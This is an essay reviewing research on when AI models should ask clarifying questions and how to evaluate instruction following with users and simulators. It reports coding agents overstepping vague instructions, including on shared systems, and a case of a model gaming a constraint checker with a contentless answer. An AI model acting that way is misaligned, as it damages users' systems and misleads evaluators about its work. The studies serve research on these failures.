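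## When a model should ask a clarifying question

A model often can't tell which habits its user has, but it still has to respond. When the manager types "make this shorter", the model has four options. It can ask whether it may cut any sections. It can cut the staffing section and tell her, so that she can object. It can return two versions, one that keeps every section and one that drops the staffing section. Or it can pick one interpretation and return the shortened memo without comment.

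When a request is ambiguous, models usually pick one reading. Su and Cardie (2026) found in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models often recognised a question as ambiguous but rarely asked what the user meant. Anthropic's Claude models were the most likely to ask. Whether guessing is a mistake depends on how often the guesses are right, how much harm a wrong guess does, and how much the user's answer would help.

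### What a question is worth

Asking is worthwhile when the expected gain from the answer is greater than the loss from asking. This is easy to calculate in a test called Build What I Mean, which measures both in points. A program called the builder reads an instruction and places coloured blocks on a grid, but many instructions leave out a colour or a number. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and each question loses 5. In *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction*, Whitten, Chen and Baddam (2026) used these point values to decide when their builder should ask.

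Let *p* be the chance that a guess is right and *q* the chance of success after asking:

value of guessing = 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

value of asking = 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) − 5 = 20*q* − 15

Asking is therefore better only if it raises the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points. When an instruction left out the number of blocks, the builder could guess by rules of thumb, such as copying the height of a neighbouring stack. These guesses were right about 65% of the time, so guessing is worth 3 points, compared with 5 for a question that always gets a usable answer. But generic questions, such as how many blocks should be in the stack, left a 23% error rate. With *q* at 0.77, asking is worth only 0.4 points, so the builder would do better to guess.

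The program answering the questions, another language model, was given only the coordinates of the finished structure, not the instruction. If there were several stacks, it couldn't identify the one the builder was referring to. Whitten and colleagues had the builder name the colour of the blocks so that the other model could find the right stack. A partner who had read the instruction would have understood the generic question, so the value of asking depended on the information the two sides shared.

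Asking questions raised the builder's accuracy from 76.7% to 94.6%, but the point penalty for asking offset most of the gain in score. The reported scores imply that the builder asked about 96 questions in 160 rounds and lost 480 points for them. The additional correct structures added about 573 points, so the net gain was about one point per question.

*CAPTURE* (2026) defines a more general penalty for asking a question, equal to a fixed amount plus the chance that the user's answer is wrong. The formula is useful only if that chance is estimated well, and the paper provides no evidence of how accurate real users' answers are.

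### When the user can correct a mistake

In a chat, unlike in the block game, the user can object to a wrong answer and the model can try again, so acting is also a way to find out what the user wants. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a method called REVOIR. The model lists several things the user might mean and estimates how well it would do by asking first or by acting and accepting a correction. It asks only if it expects to do better that way. When simulated users could correct wrong answers, a small model using REVOIR asked fewer questions, while the other methods asked more.

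The same reasoning applies to the memo. Suppose the model's guess is wrong 35% of the time. A mistake the manager notices takes her a minute to correct, while one she misses takes 30 minutes to explain to the director. She notices half of the mistakes if the model doesn't mention its guess, but 95% if it adds a note such as "I cut the staffing section". Answering a question takes her half a minute and removes the need to guess.

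| Option | Expected cost to the manager |
|---|---|
| Silent guess | 0.35 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 30) = 5.4 minutes |
| Guess with a note | 0.35 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 30) = 0.9 minutes |
| Question | 0.5 minutes |

If the model wrote two versions, she would have to spend time comparing them. Asking the question is slightly better here, but if she has gone into a meeting and can't answer for an hour, the note is better. If the model were about to delete the only copy of the memo, a note afterwards would be no use, so it should ask first and wait for her answer.

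### Coding agents and thin instructions

Coding agents can do that kind of damage because they run commands on real systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents take more care when an instruction is vague or a mistake would be serious. It used 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, with each instruction written in 32 ways. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared system. A vague version might refer to the target only as "the old one" when several items fit. A program then checked what the agent had changed.

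The study covered five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Depending on the combination, the agent changed something the user hadn't meant or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where it acted. The range was 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, including those where the agent didn't act.

How precisely the instruction named the target mattered most. When the target was named exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest descriptions. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could affect a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it couldn't (65.5%), although by the cost rule they should have been much more reluctant when a shared system was at risk.

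Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the intended action became vaguer. Perhaps this is because an agent that sees four old branches can ask which one the user means, while an agent that doesn't know what the user is trying to achieve has no question that specific to ask.

The harness also affected how often the model asked. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini ended 31.8% of its runs with a question in the Codex harness, but only 10.5% in the OpenCode harness. Ji and colleagues suggest that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, which makes asking a more obvious choice. They recommend such tools, but they didn't test the effect of adding or removing one, and the two harnesses differ in other ways.

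Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, but it overstepped at about the same rate (32.6% of runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode). It also got fewer runs right, 15.5% in Codex compared with 25.3% in OpenCode. So the extra questions don't seem to have replaced the harmful guesses. The questions might still have helped if answered, but a run that ended with a question never got an answer. The models were also either small or now well behind the best, and Ji and colleagues had switched off the confirmation steps that many users keep on.

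### Research agents that state their assumptions

A wrong guess is harder to spot in a long report. Deep research agents search the web and write reports with citations, often for people who don't know the subject well. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one such agent. In 176 cases, a researcher's final question contained information missing from the original. The researchers had left out the scope of the question in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%.

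Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from existing test questions and gave both versions to three agents: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools. Removing the scope or a technical term usually made the agents' reports significantly worse at answering the original question. But the citations supported the reports' claims as well as before, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

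Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went on, and rarely asked. In three of the four conditions, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports by agents that noticed nothing. Agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, so this doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. The test also left out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that someone can read it and object.

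The timing of a stated assumption also matters. A user who learns on page 12 that the agent covered only American hospitals has already waited for the report and read most of it. If the agent had said this before it began searching, the user could have corrected it with almost no effort.

### Asking too much

Telling a model to ask whenever a request is ambiguous can cause the opposite problem. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 ambiguous general knowledge questions, database queries and chart requests in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*. A simulated user had a short list of preferences that settled what the request meant. It revealed a preference only when the model asked about it or got it wrong, and otherwise told the model to use its best judgement. The table shows the results for general knowledge questions. The first three numeric columns are averages per conversation, and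 irrelevant questions count for more once the user has revealed more.

| Instruction to GPT-5.4 | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations with none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 32% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 25% |
| Tuned instructions | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39% |

When told to ask clarifying questions, the model made far fewer wrong assumptions, but it kept splitting settled points into finer ones, asked users to confirm what it had already worked out, and asked about format when the content was unclear. A program wrote the tuned instructions by reviewing 600 conversations and giving advice on how to avoid their mistakes. For charts, simply telling the model to ask raised the share of conversations without any of these problems from 20% to 30%.

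The test exaggerates how often a guess would be wrong in ordinary use, because it gives every possible meaning of a question equal weight, while real users favour some meanings over others. Dutta and colleagues turned 1,142 general knowledge questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each meaning. A model that always answered immediately with one meaning per question could therefore be right at the first attempt in only about 31% of conversations. Without instructions, GPT-5.4 had clean conversations 32% of the time.

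GPT-5.4 tended to choose the most prominent meaning, such as the American version of something over the British one, so its wrong guesses would keep affecting the same people.

### Questions that users can answer

A relevant question is still useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this in *Asking What Matters*, using software bug reports with some information removed. A model asked questions about each report, GPT-5 answered them from the complete version, and a separate coding agent tried to fix the bug.

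The agent fixed 22.4% of bugs without any questions and 41.6% with the complete report. When GPT-5 asked the questions, an average of 5.1 per bug, the agent fixed 35.6%. With Clariti, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained to ask questions, it fixed 36.8% with an average of 3.0. That is only three more bugs out of 250, but with about 40% fewer questions.

Even so, only about 37% of the questions from either model were about details missing from the short report but present in the complete one. The answerable questions tended to be about things a user could see or copy, such as an error message or the Python version. Others were about the software's inner workings, such as the order in which its components run. The complete report is a rough guide to what people know, since someone reporting a bug may know less than it contains or be able to look up more.

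Clariti's training rewarded questions for being new, specific to the bug, answerable and important to the fix. Without the reward for answerability, success fell 12 points to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's instructions and do harm. However, the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain the drop in success, so something else about the questions probably changed too.

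### Training a model to ask

Asking good questions requires at least two skills: knowing when to ask and what to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained small models with CIGAsk, a method that rewards each skill separately. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", a tax figure, and the table gives different values for 2018 and 2019.

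During training, the model attempts each request five times. It can ask a simulated user up to three questions before it answers. Each attempt earns points for how closely the final answer matches the correct one, plus two further rewards. Training then makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

One of these rewards is for what the model asks. A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with the user's reply and again with the reply removed:

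information gain = ln P(correct answer | with reply) − ln P(correct answer | without reply)

Suppose the copy gives the correct figure a probability of 0.2 without the user's reply. If the model asks which year the user means, the answer "2019" might raise the probability to 0.6. The gain is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, and CIGAsk multiplies it by 0.3 to get a reward of 0.33. If the model just asks for more context, the user may repeat the request, in which case the probability stays at 0.2 and the reward is zero.

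The other reward is for when the model asks, and it relies on human labels of which requests are ambiguous.

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The score for not asking a question when a request is clear is deliberately set to zero. If the model earned a bonus instead, it could get most of the available points by never asking, because clear requests are more common in two of the three training sets.

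On financial questions, the larger of the two trained models asked clarifying questions on 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 for overlap with the correct wording. The same model after ordinary training on examples never asked, and its answers scored 0.581. Without the reward for when to ask, the model asked questions on only 17.1% of ambiguous requests. Without the reward for what to ask, it asked questions on 76.3% of them, but its answers after asking were worse. When the model in training, rather than a frozen copy, judged the questions, the overall score fell to 0.607.

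The model asks unnecessary questions on 26% of clear requests. Because only 16% of the requests in this dataset are labeled ambiguous, about six in ten of its questions would go to users whose requests are labeled clear. Out of 100 requests, it would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones.

Those labels, like raters' preferences, reflect the norms of the people who made them. If the labellers all take "shorter" to mean trimming the wording, training will penalise the model for asking what the user meant, even when the user meant something else. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work unevenly across groups who phrase things differently.

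In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) reward a question for making the user's true goal more probable, rather than for making the correct answer more probable. They measure the change with the model being trained, a choice that hurt CIGAsk. Their simulated user reveals a detail only in reply to a specific question, because a more generous user would teach the model that vague questions work. In customer service tasks, the trained model raised the success rate of five agents by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps per conversation.

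A question can also reveal something about the user without helping with the task. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers is informative but can't affect the choice, while asking about a deadline can settle it. *CONTRA* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming by looking for questions whose answers would change what the program does.

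CLEAT directly measures how asking a question affects the task. The model continues a conversation twice from the same point, with the same hidden goal, once after asking a chosen question and once in its usual way. The difference between the two results is the value of that question. A second, smaller model learns to predict this value and, in use, prompts a question only if the prediction is above zero.

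The value of a question changes during training because the model needs the answer less as it improves at guessing, but gains more from it as it improves at using answers. When Huang and colleagues trained the smaller model at the start and then froze it while the main model learned, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

With CLEAT, a small Qwen model succeeded on 63.7% of travel-planning tasks, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative and 43.8% for a version of the information-gain reward. CLEAT's lead was much smaller on several other tests. On requests with missing information, the model resolved every missing point in only about 35% of cases. CLEAT also has to replay a conversation from the same point with the same hidden goal, which is easy with a simulated user but impractical with a person.

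Models may still ask too few questions after training. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), models that had to ask a fixed number of questions asked much better ones after training. But if the same models could choose when to stop, they stopped too soon and missed some details.

### What the two accounts recommend

On the deficit account, the best remedy is to train models to guess better. A higher *p* makes questions less necessary, and users would rather have the right memo than a good question about it. Training a model to notice gaps and ask about them also fits this account, because asking well is a skill. But if four branches are equally old and nothing on the system distinguishes them, even a highly skilled model can't tell which one the user means by "the old one".

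More reasoning doesn't necessarily lead a model to ask more clarifying questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked for less clarification at higher reasoning settings, apparently because it spent the extra effort on its answer rather than on checking whether it had understood the question.

On the mismatch account, all of this is right, and the model should also show the user how it interpreted the request. The simplest way is a short note at the top of the reply, which OpenAI already asks of its models when they make a guess. The mediator that rewrites a scattered conversation as one request could also show its version to the user before the assistant acts on it. Either would give the manager the same evidence of understanding as a colleague asking, "So just the wording, then?"

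It also recommends learning a user's habits, so that the model doesn't have to keep asking the same question. Some evidence suggests that knowing about users helps. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on household tasks in which simulated users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. For new users, it satisfied 49.5% of preferences without examples and 56.0% when it could read other users' profiles, a gain of 6.5 points. The gain was only slightly larger, at 7.3 points, when the examples included the user's own profile. The benefit may therefore have come mostly from learning what people tend to care about rather than from recognising an individual.

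The third recommendation is to help users see what a model assumes, so that they can adjust too. Ji and colleagues advise users of coding agents to name the exact target, because agents handled a vague purpose much better than a vague target. This advice is more useful than a general instruction to "be specific" because it identifies which gaps the model fills badly.

One objection is that all this shifts work onto users. Someone who only wants a memo shortened has to answer questions, check assumptions and learn how the model works. The burden is heaviest for people who don't know the subject, because they may not understand a question that uses a technical term or realise that a stated assumption is wrong. People also stop paying attention, and confirmations they give automatically don't protect anyone. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding tool approve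 93% of requests for permission.

When a model guesses silently and gets it wrong, the user has to notice the mistake, work out what caused it and ask again, which usually takes longer than answering a question. The rule for when to ask already counts the user's time, so a developer who applies it honestly will have the model ask only when asking saves effort overall. The rule also favours questions that users can answer from what they see, such as "Should I keep the staffing section?"

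This answers the objection on average but not for every user. A model that guesses the majority's reading and adds a note will make little work for most people, but the minority will have to correct it almost every time. For those users, remembering corrections matters more than asking better questions. For example, a manager who has said once that the staffing section can be cut shouldn't have to repeat it the next week.

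## How to evaluate the pair and not only the model

Most tests of instruction-following can't measure how well a model asks questions or learns from corrections, because they have no user who replies. The test designer writes an instruction, decides what counts as following it, and scores a single answer.

### Requirements that a program can check

The best-known of these tests is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It has 541 prompts with one to three requirements each. The requirements come in 25 kinds, such as a minimum number of words, a keyword that must appear three times, or a ban on commas. A short program checks each requirement. Under the strict score, an answer that should end with "P.S. I do like the cake" fails if the model puts that sentence in bold. Under the loose score, it passes because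 the program also checks the answer without bold marks, the first line or the last line. GPT-4 met every requirement in 76.9% of prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one.

This method suits explicit requirements, because a word counter is consistent and nobody has to guess what the user meant. But it can only check what appears in the answer. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to read each file individually, which leaves no trace in the text. Zhou, Lu and colleagues avoided requests such as "write with a funny tone" because it is unclear what would count as meeting them. To include "make this shorter", they would have had to change it to something like "use at most 300 words", which sets a limit the manager left open. A reply that only asked her how much to cut would fail a minimum word count but pass a ban on commas.

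An answer can also pass such checks without doing the task at all. IFBench, a harder successor from 2025, has 58 kinds of requirement, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). In one case from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its answer. It returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full marks. Three judging models gave that answer 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for its answer to the same request without the constraint. Among the frontier models tested in the paper, those with higher constraint scores tended to give worse answers.

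Training on these checks makes the problem worse. In five configurations of small models, it raised Yoon and colleagues' average constraint score from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100 but lowered answer quality from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tries to close this loophole by scoring the content as well. The test asks for a document with set sections. In one task, the section on the history of the ice hockey world championships must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and explain how the event began. A program checks the language and counts the uses of "tournament", and a model judges the content, so an answer that ignores the topic scores very low. However, the test's makers still decide what each section should contain, and the user never replies.

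### When annotators disagree

Someone has to judge the requirements that a program can't check, and people often disagree about them. For *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), trained students judged whether responses met each requirement of an instruction, with two students for each response. Their agreement at the first attempt, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67. Kappa discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

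κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators marked 74.6% of requirements in the final set as met. Two people who each said "met" that often at random would agree 62% of the time (0.746² + 0.254²). A kappa of 0.67 therefore implies that the students agreed on about 87.5% of requirements and disagreed on one in eight. This estimate is rough because the 74.6% comes from a later stage. Disagreement is probably higher for ordinary requests, since the researchers had already removed ambiguous instructions.

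Agreement between human raters varies with the task. In *AgentCollabBench* (2026), two people judging whether an agent had broken a stated constraint agreed on 89.3% of 75 items. In *IHBench* (2026), raters of voice assistants agreed only 72% to 73% of the time.

Small disagreements add up when a response has to meet every requirement. Instructions in *IF-RewardBench* average 5.38 requirements. If two annotators agree on each requirement 87.5% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they would agree on every requirement for only about half of the responses (0.875^5.38 ≈ 0.49). If the disagreements are all mistakes, each annotator is wrong on about 6.7% of requirements and would give full marks to only about 69% of responses from a model that met every requirement.

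More annotators would average out careless mistakes, but not differences in interpretation. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two collections in which several people had compared the same pairs of answers. The annotators disagreed about which was better in 39% of examples in one collection and 24% in the other. About a fifth of these disagreements involved an underspecified request, and about two-fifths involved length. For example, when a user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a type of database), one answer described itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt, both of which are reasonable readings of the request.

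These annotators were stating preferences, not judging whether a model had followed an instruction, so the rates don't transfer directly to instruction following. Adding more annotators would only measure the majority's reading more precisely, and a model could still get a perfect score by always following that reading. Zhang and colleagues also found that automated judges consistently pick a winner even when people are split, and can give a model a lower score for asking what the user meant.

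Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest letting annotators select every rating they consider reasonable. When they compared automated judges of toxic comments, the usual method, which forces annotators to choose one rating, selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. For the memo, annotators could accept both the trimmed version and the one without its staffing section. That would stop the test from penalising a reasonable reading, but it wouldn't show which version the manager wanted.

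### A bow of 180 degrees

Some tests score models against a shared human view of what is appropriate. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has 137 questions about social situations, set mainly in China. A model ranks three responses from best to worst and is correct only if its whole order matches the answer key. The researchers wrote the key and other specialists reviewed it, so it represents expert consensus rather than a poll. Fourteen adults who took the test matched the key on 70.4% of questions, while five models averaged 75.1%. On questions about communication, the adults matched it 51.8% of the time and the models 42.8%.

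One communication question describes a first meeting and includes the option of "bowing at 180 degrees". Ten of the 14 people ranked this option worst, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second in all three attempts. One participant said such a bow was implausible in real life, but GPT-5.5 interpreted it as a sign of politeness.

The models may apply a different norm for how much deference is too much, or they may not account for what a 180-degree bow would look like. The score counts both as the same error. Four of the people also didn't rank the bow worst, and nobody knows whether their reasons were the same as GPT-5.5's. If researchers published how many people chose each order, readers could see whether a minority of people or none chose the same order as a model.

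The models also differed from one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus got every question about nonverbal communication right, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 got every one wrong.

### Removing a detail from a task

NICE describes each situation fully. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested what happens when an instruction leaves something out. They started with office, coding and software-tool tasks on which agents had already shown some success. A language model identified the parts of each instruction that gave the goal, a constraint, an input such as a file, or background context, and then deleted one or two of them. Agents attempted the shortened version several times, and the researchers classified the missing detail by the results:

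- Critical: every attempt failed.
- Divergent: some attempts succeeded, but the results varied.
- Benign: the agents always filled the gap correctly.

This method produced 285 underspecified tasks. It is a better way to find important gaps than asking someone whether an instruction looks vague, because many vague instructions cause no trouble.

On 100 of these tasks, which involved software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% without asking questions and on 78% when it could ask a simulated user. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions per attempt. When the researchers told Sonnet that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts and gained 25.6 points in partial progress. When they told it that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7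 points, so the extra questions helped much less than the first ones did.

The success rates don't measure how much vague instructions hurt in everyday use, because Pu and colleagues chose the mix of tasks, and the missing detail was critical in half of these 100 tasks. The comparisons between models, and between asking and not asking, are more informative.

LHAW also leaves out most of the cases that matter for a mismatch. Suppose the original instruction asks for all users aged 18 to 34 and the pipeline deletes the age range. An agent that lists every user has followed the shortened instruction. Pu and colleagues class such cases as new tasks and discard them, and they also exclude requests with several valid readings. These exclusions make sense for a study of missing information, but they leave the original instruction as the only correct reading.

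### How well programs play the user

LHAW simulates the user with a program that answers questions about the deleted details and tells the agent to use its judgement on everything else. Many other tests also simulate users, so a model's score depends partly on how realistic the simulation is.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both groups played customers with the same agent in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer service test in which an agent changes orders or flights.

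To compare their behaviour, the researchers measured how often each group did things such as expressing uncertainty or repeating themselves. With *M* as the simulator's rate and *H* as the human rate, the score is:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

If people objected in 10% of messages and a simulator in 2%, the simulator would score 33 on that measure. The overall score averages four groups of such measures with one score for how often the agent succeeded and another for how users rated the conversation. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

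The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, were seldom unsure, and quietly changed course after an agent's mistake when a person would have complained. This made the task easier and raised the agent's success rate. The simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. Neither more capable models nor models built to simulate users were reliably more realistic. The four specialised simulators in the main results scored no higher than 67.2.

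Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that the choice of user simulator alone can change an agent's score. With GPT-4o as the agent, success on τ-bench's retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did, a gap that would look like real progress if it separated two agents.

They also report that simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and moderate tasks too easy. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had completed in three of the five. But the researchers sorted the tasks by those same five runs. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of this pattern would appear even if the simulator behaved exactly like a person.

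Their comparison of user groups doesn't have this problem. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference, which a test with one simulated user can't reveal, remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI.

Simulators sometimes break their own instructions too. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that they did so in nearly a quarter of the runs counted as successes. Many simulators also can't give up, because the test fixes their goal in advance. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) criticises this in tests of sales conversations, where real customers often decide not to buy.

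These faults can bias a comparison of the two accounts in either direction. A cooperative simulator that states everything clearly hides mismatches because it leaves little room for different readings. A passive simulator, like the one in Laban and colleagues' test that never objected to a wrong guess, leaves in place misunderstandings that a real person would have corrected.

### A test of the pair

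To tell a mismatch from a deficit, researchers need a right answer that comes from the person giving the instruction. A reference game can provide one if it uses edited texts instead of tangrams. The director sees a memo and six edited versions, one marked as the target, and asks for the target in their own words. The matcher sees the same versions, can ask questions, and picks one. People and models can play either role, so researchers can run all four pairings and test the scores against the skill-only model.

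People who already know the target may write more carefully than people with only a rough idea of what they want, so the director should choose the target in some rounds. Experimenters should tell only half the participants whether their partner is a person or a model, which would separate the effects of participants' beliefs from those of the model's behaviour.

The human participants should come from several groups, such as speakers of different dialects, and autistic and non-autistic people. Pairing people within and across these groups would show how much of any gap is ordinary variation among people. Each model should play with copies of itself and with models from other developers, to separate conventions specific to that model from those that models share.

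Researchers should also record the time people spend, the words they type and the corrections they make, and ask them how much effort it took to answer questions, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues' survey did. If two pairs both reach 90% accuracy, the one that needs two messages is much more useful than the one that needs 12.

The matcher could privately mark its current choice after every message, which would help show where a misunderstanding began. Two coders would then examine the message after which the choice first went wrong. If the words described a version other than the target, the director made an error. If they ruled out the matcher's choice, the matcher made an error. If they fitted both the target and the matcher's choice, the director and matcher began to understand the words differently at that message. *Counsel* (2026) offers some precedent, since it had people check whether automated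 judges had correctly identified the step where an agent went wrong.

The coders are people, so they might judge a model's words by human habits. To check for this, the researchers could show the same message to new matchers, both people and models. If other models pick the target from it and people don't, the message was clear to models but not to people. Requests written by people would need the same check.

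### How many pairs it would take

Suppose success is around 80% and the researchers want to detect a gap of ten percentage points between the average of the two same-type pairings and the average of the two mixed ones. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the number of independent trials in each pairing is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² = 7.84 × 0.16 / 0.01 ≈ 126

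Trials by the same two partners aren't independent, because some pairs are better than others throughout. If each pair plays 50 rounds and the correlation between rounds within a pair is 0.1, the researchers have to multiply the number of trials by:

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9

That gives about 743 trials, or 15 pairs, for each pairing. The experiment would need 60 pairs and 60 human participants, with 30 in the human pairs and 30 who play with a model.

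The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and at 0.3 each pairing would need 40 pairs. Longer games wouldn't help much, because even at 0.1 no number of rounds could reduce the requirement below 13 pairs. The 2020 story experiment had only three chains of each type.

The calculation compares ordinary averages, while the skill-only limit is a geometric mean. This makes little difference if the same-type scores are similar. For example, scores of 90% and 70% have an average of 80% and a geometric mean of 79.4%. If the scores are far apart, the researchers should calculate the sample size for the geometric mean instead.

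Fifteen pairs of copies of one model also represent only that model. To generalize, the researchers would need to repeat the test with several models, and they would need even more people to get a reliable result for each group of users.

### The case for scoring the model alone

One-sided scores have advantages. A developer can run IFEval on every new version of a model at little cost, and anyone can repeat the test and get comparable results. An experiment with 60 people is much slower, and next year's participants may have picked up new habits from newer models. With one-sided scores, the developer also remains responsible for the result, whereas a company whose model did badly in a test of pairs could blame the users for writing poor requests.

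For explicit requirements, such as an exact word count, these advantages are decisive. For open requests, a cheap and repeatable score may only measure how closely a model agrees with the test's author. Researchers can check this by periodically comparing such scores with the results people get with the model. Bean and colleagues did this for medical advice and found that neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted well how real users did.

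Part of the experiment with pairs could also become an automatic test. Once researchers have recorded several hundred requests from different people, along with the version each person was trying to get, they can give the same requests to any new model and score its choices. RIFTS also uses real requests, but it relies on inferring what users needed from what they did next, whereas here the target is known from the start. A model can't get answers to its questions from recorded requests, so researchers would still need the full experiment to test how partners repair a misunderstanding.

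Evaluators can test users and models as pairs and still hold developers responsible for failures. Classifying each breakdown by cause separates the model's plain errors from differences in interpretation, and a difference in interpretation leaves open whether the user or the model should change. If a model understands speakers of one dialect much better than speakers of another, a test written in the first dialect will give it a good score. Testing it with both groups reveals a problem for the developer to fix.
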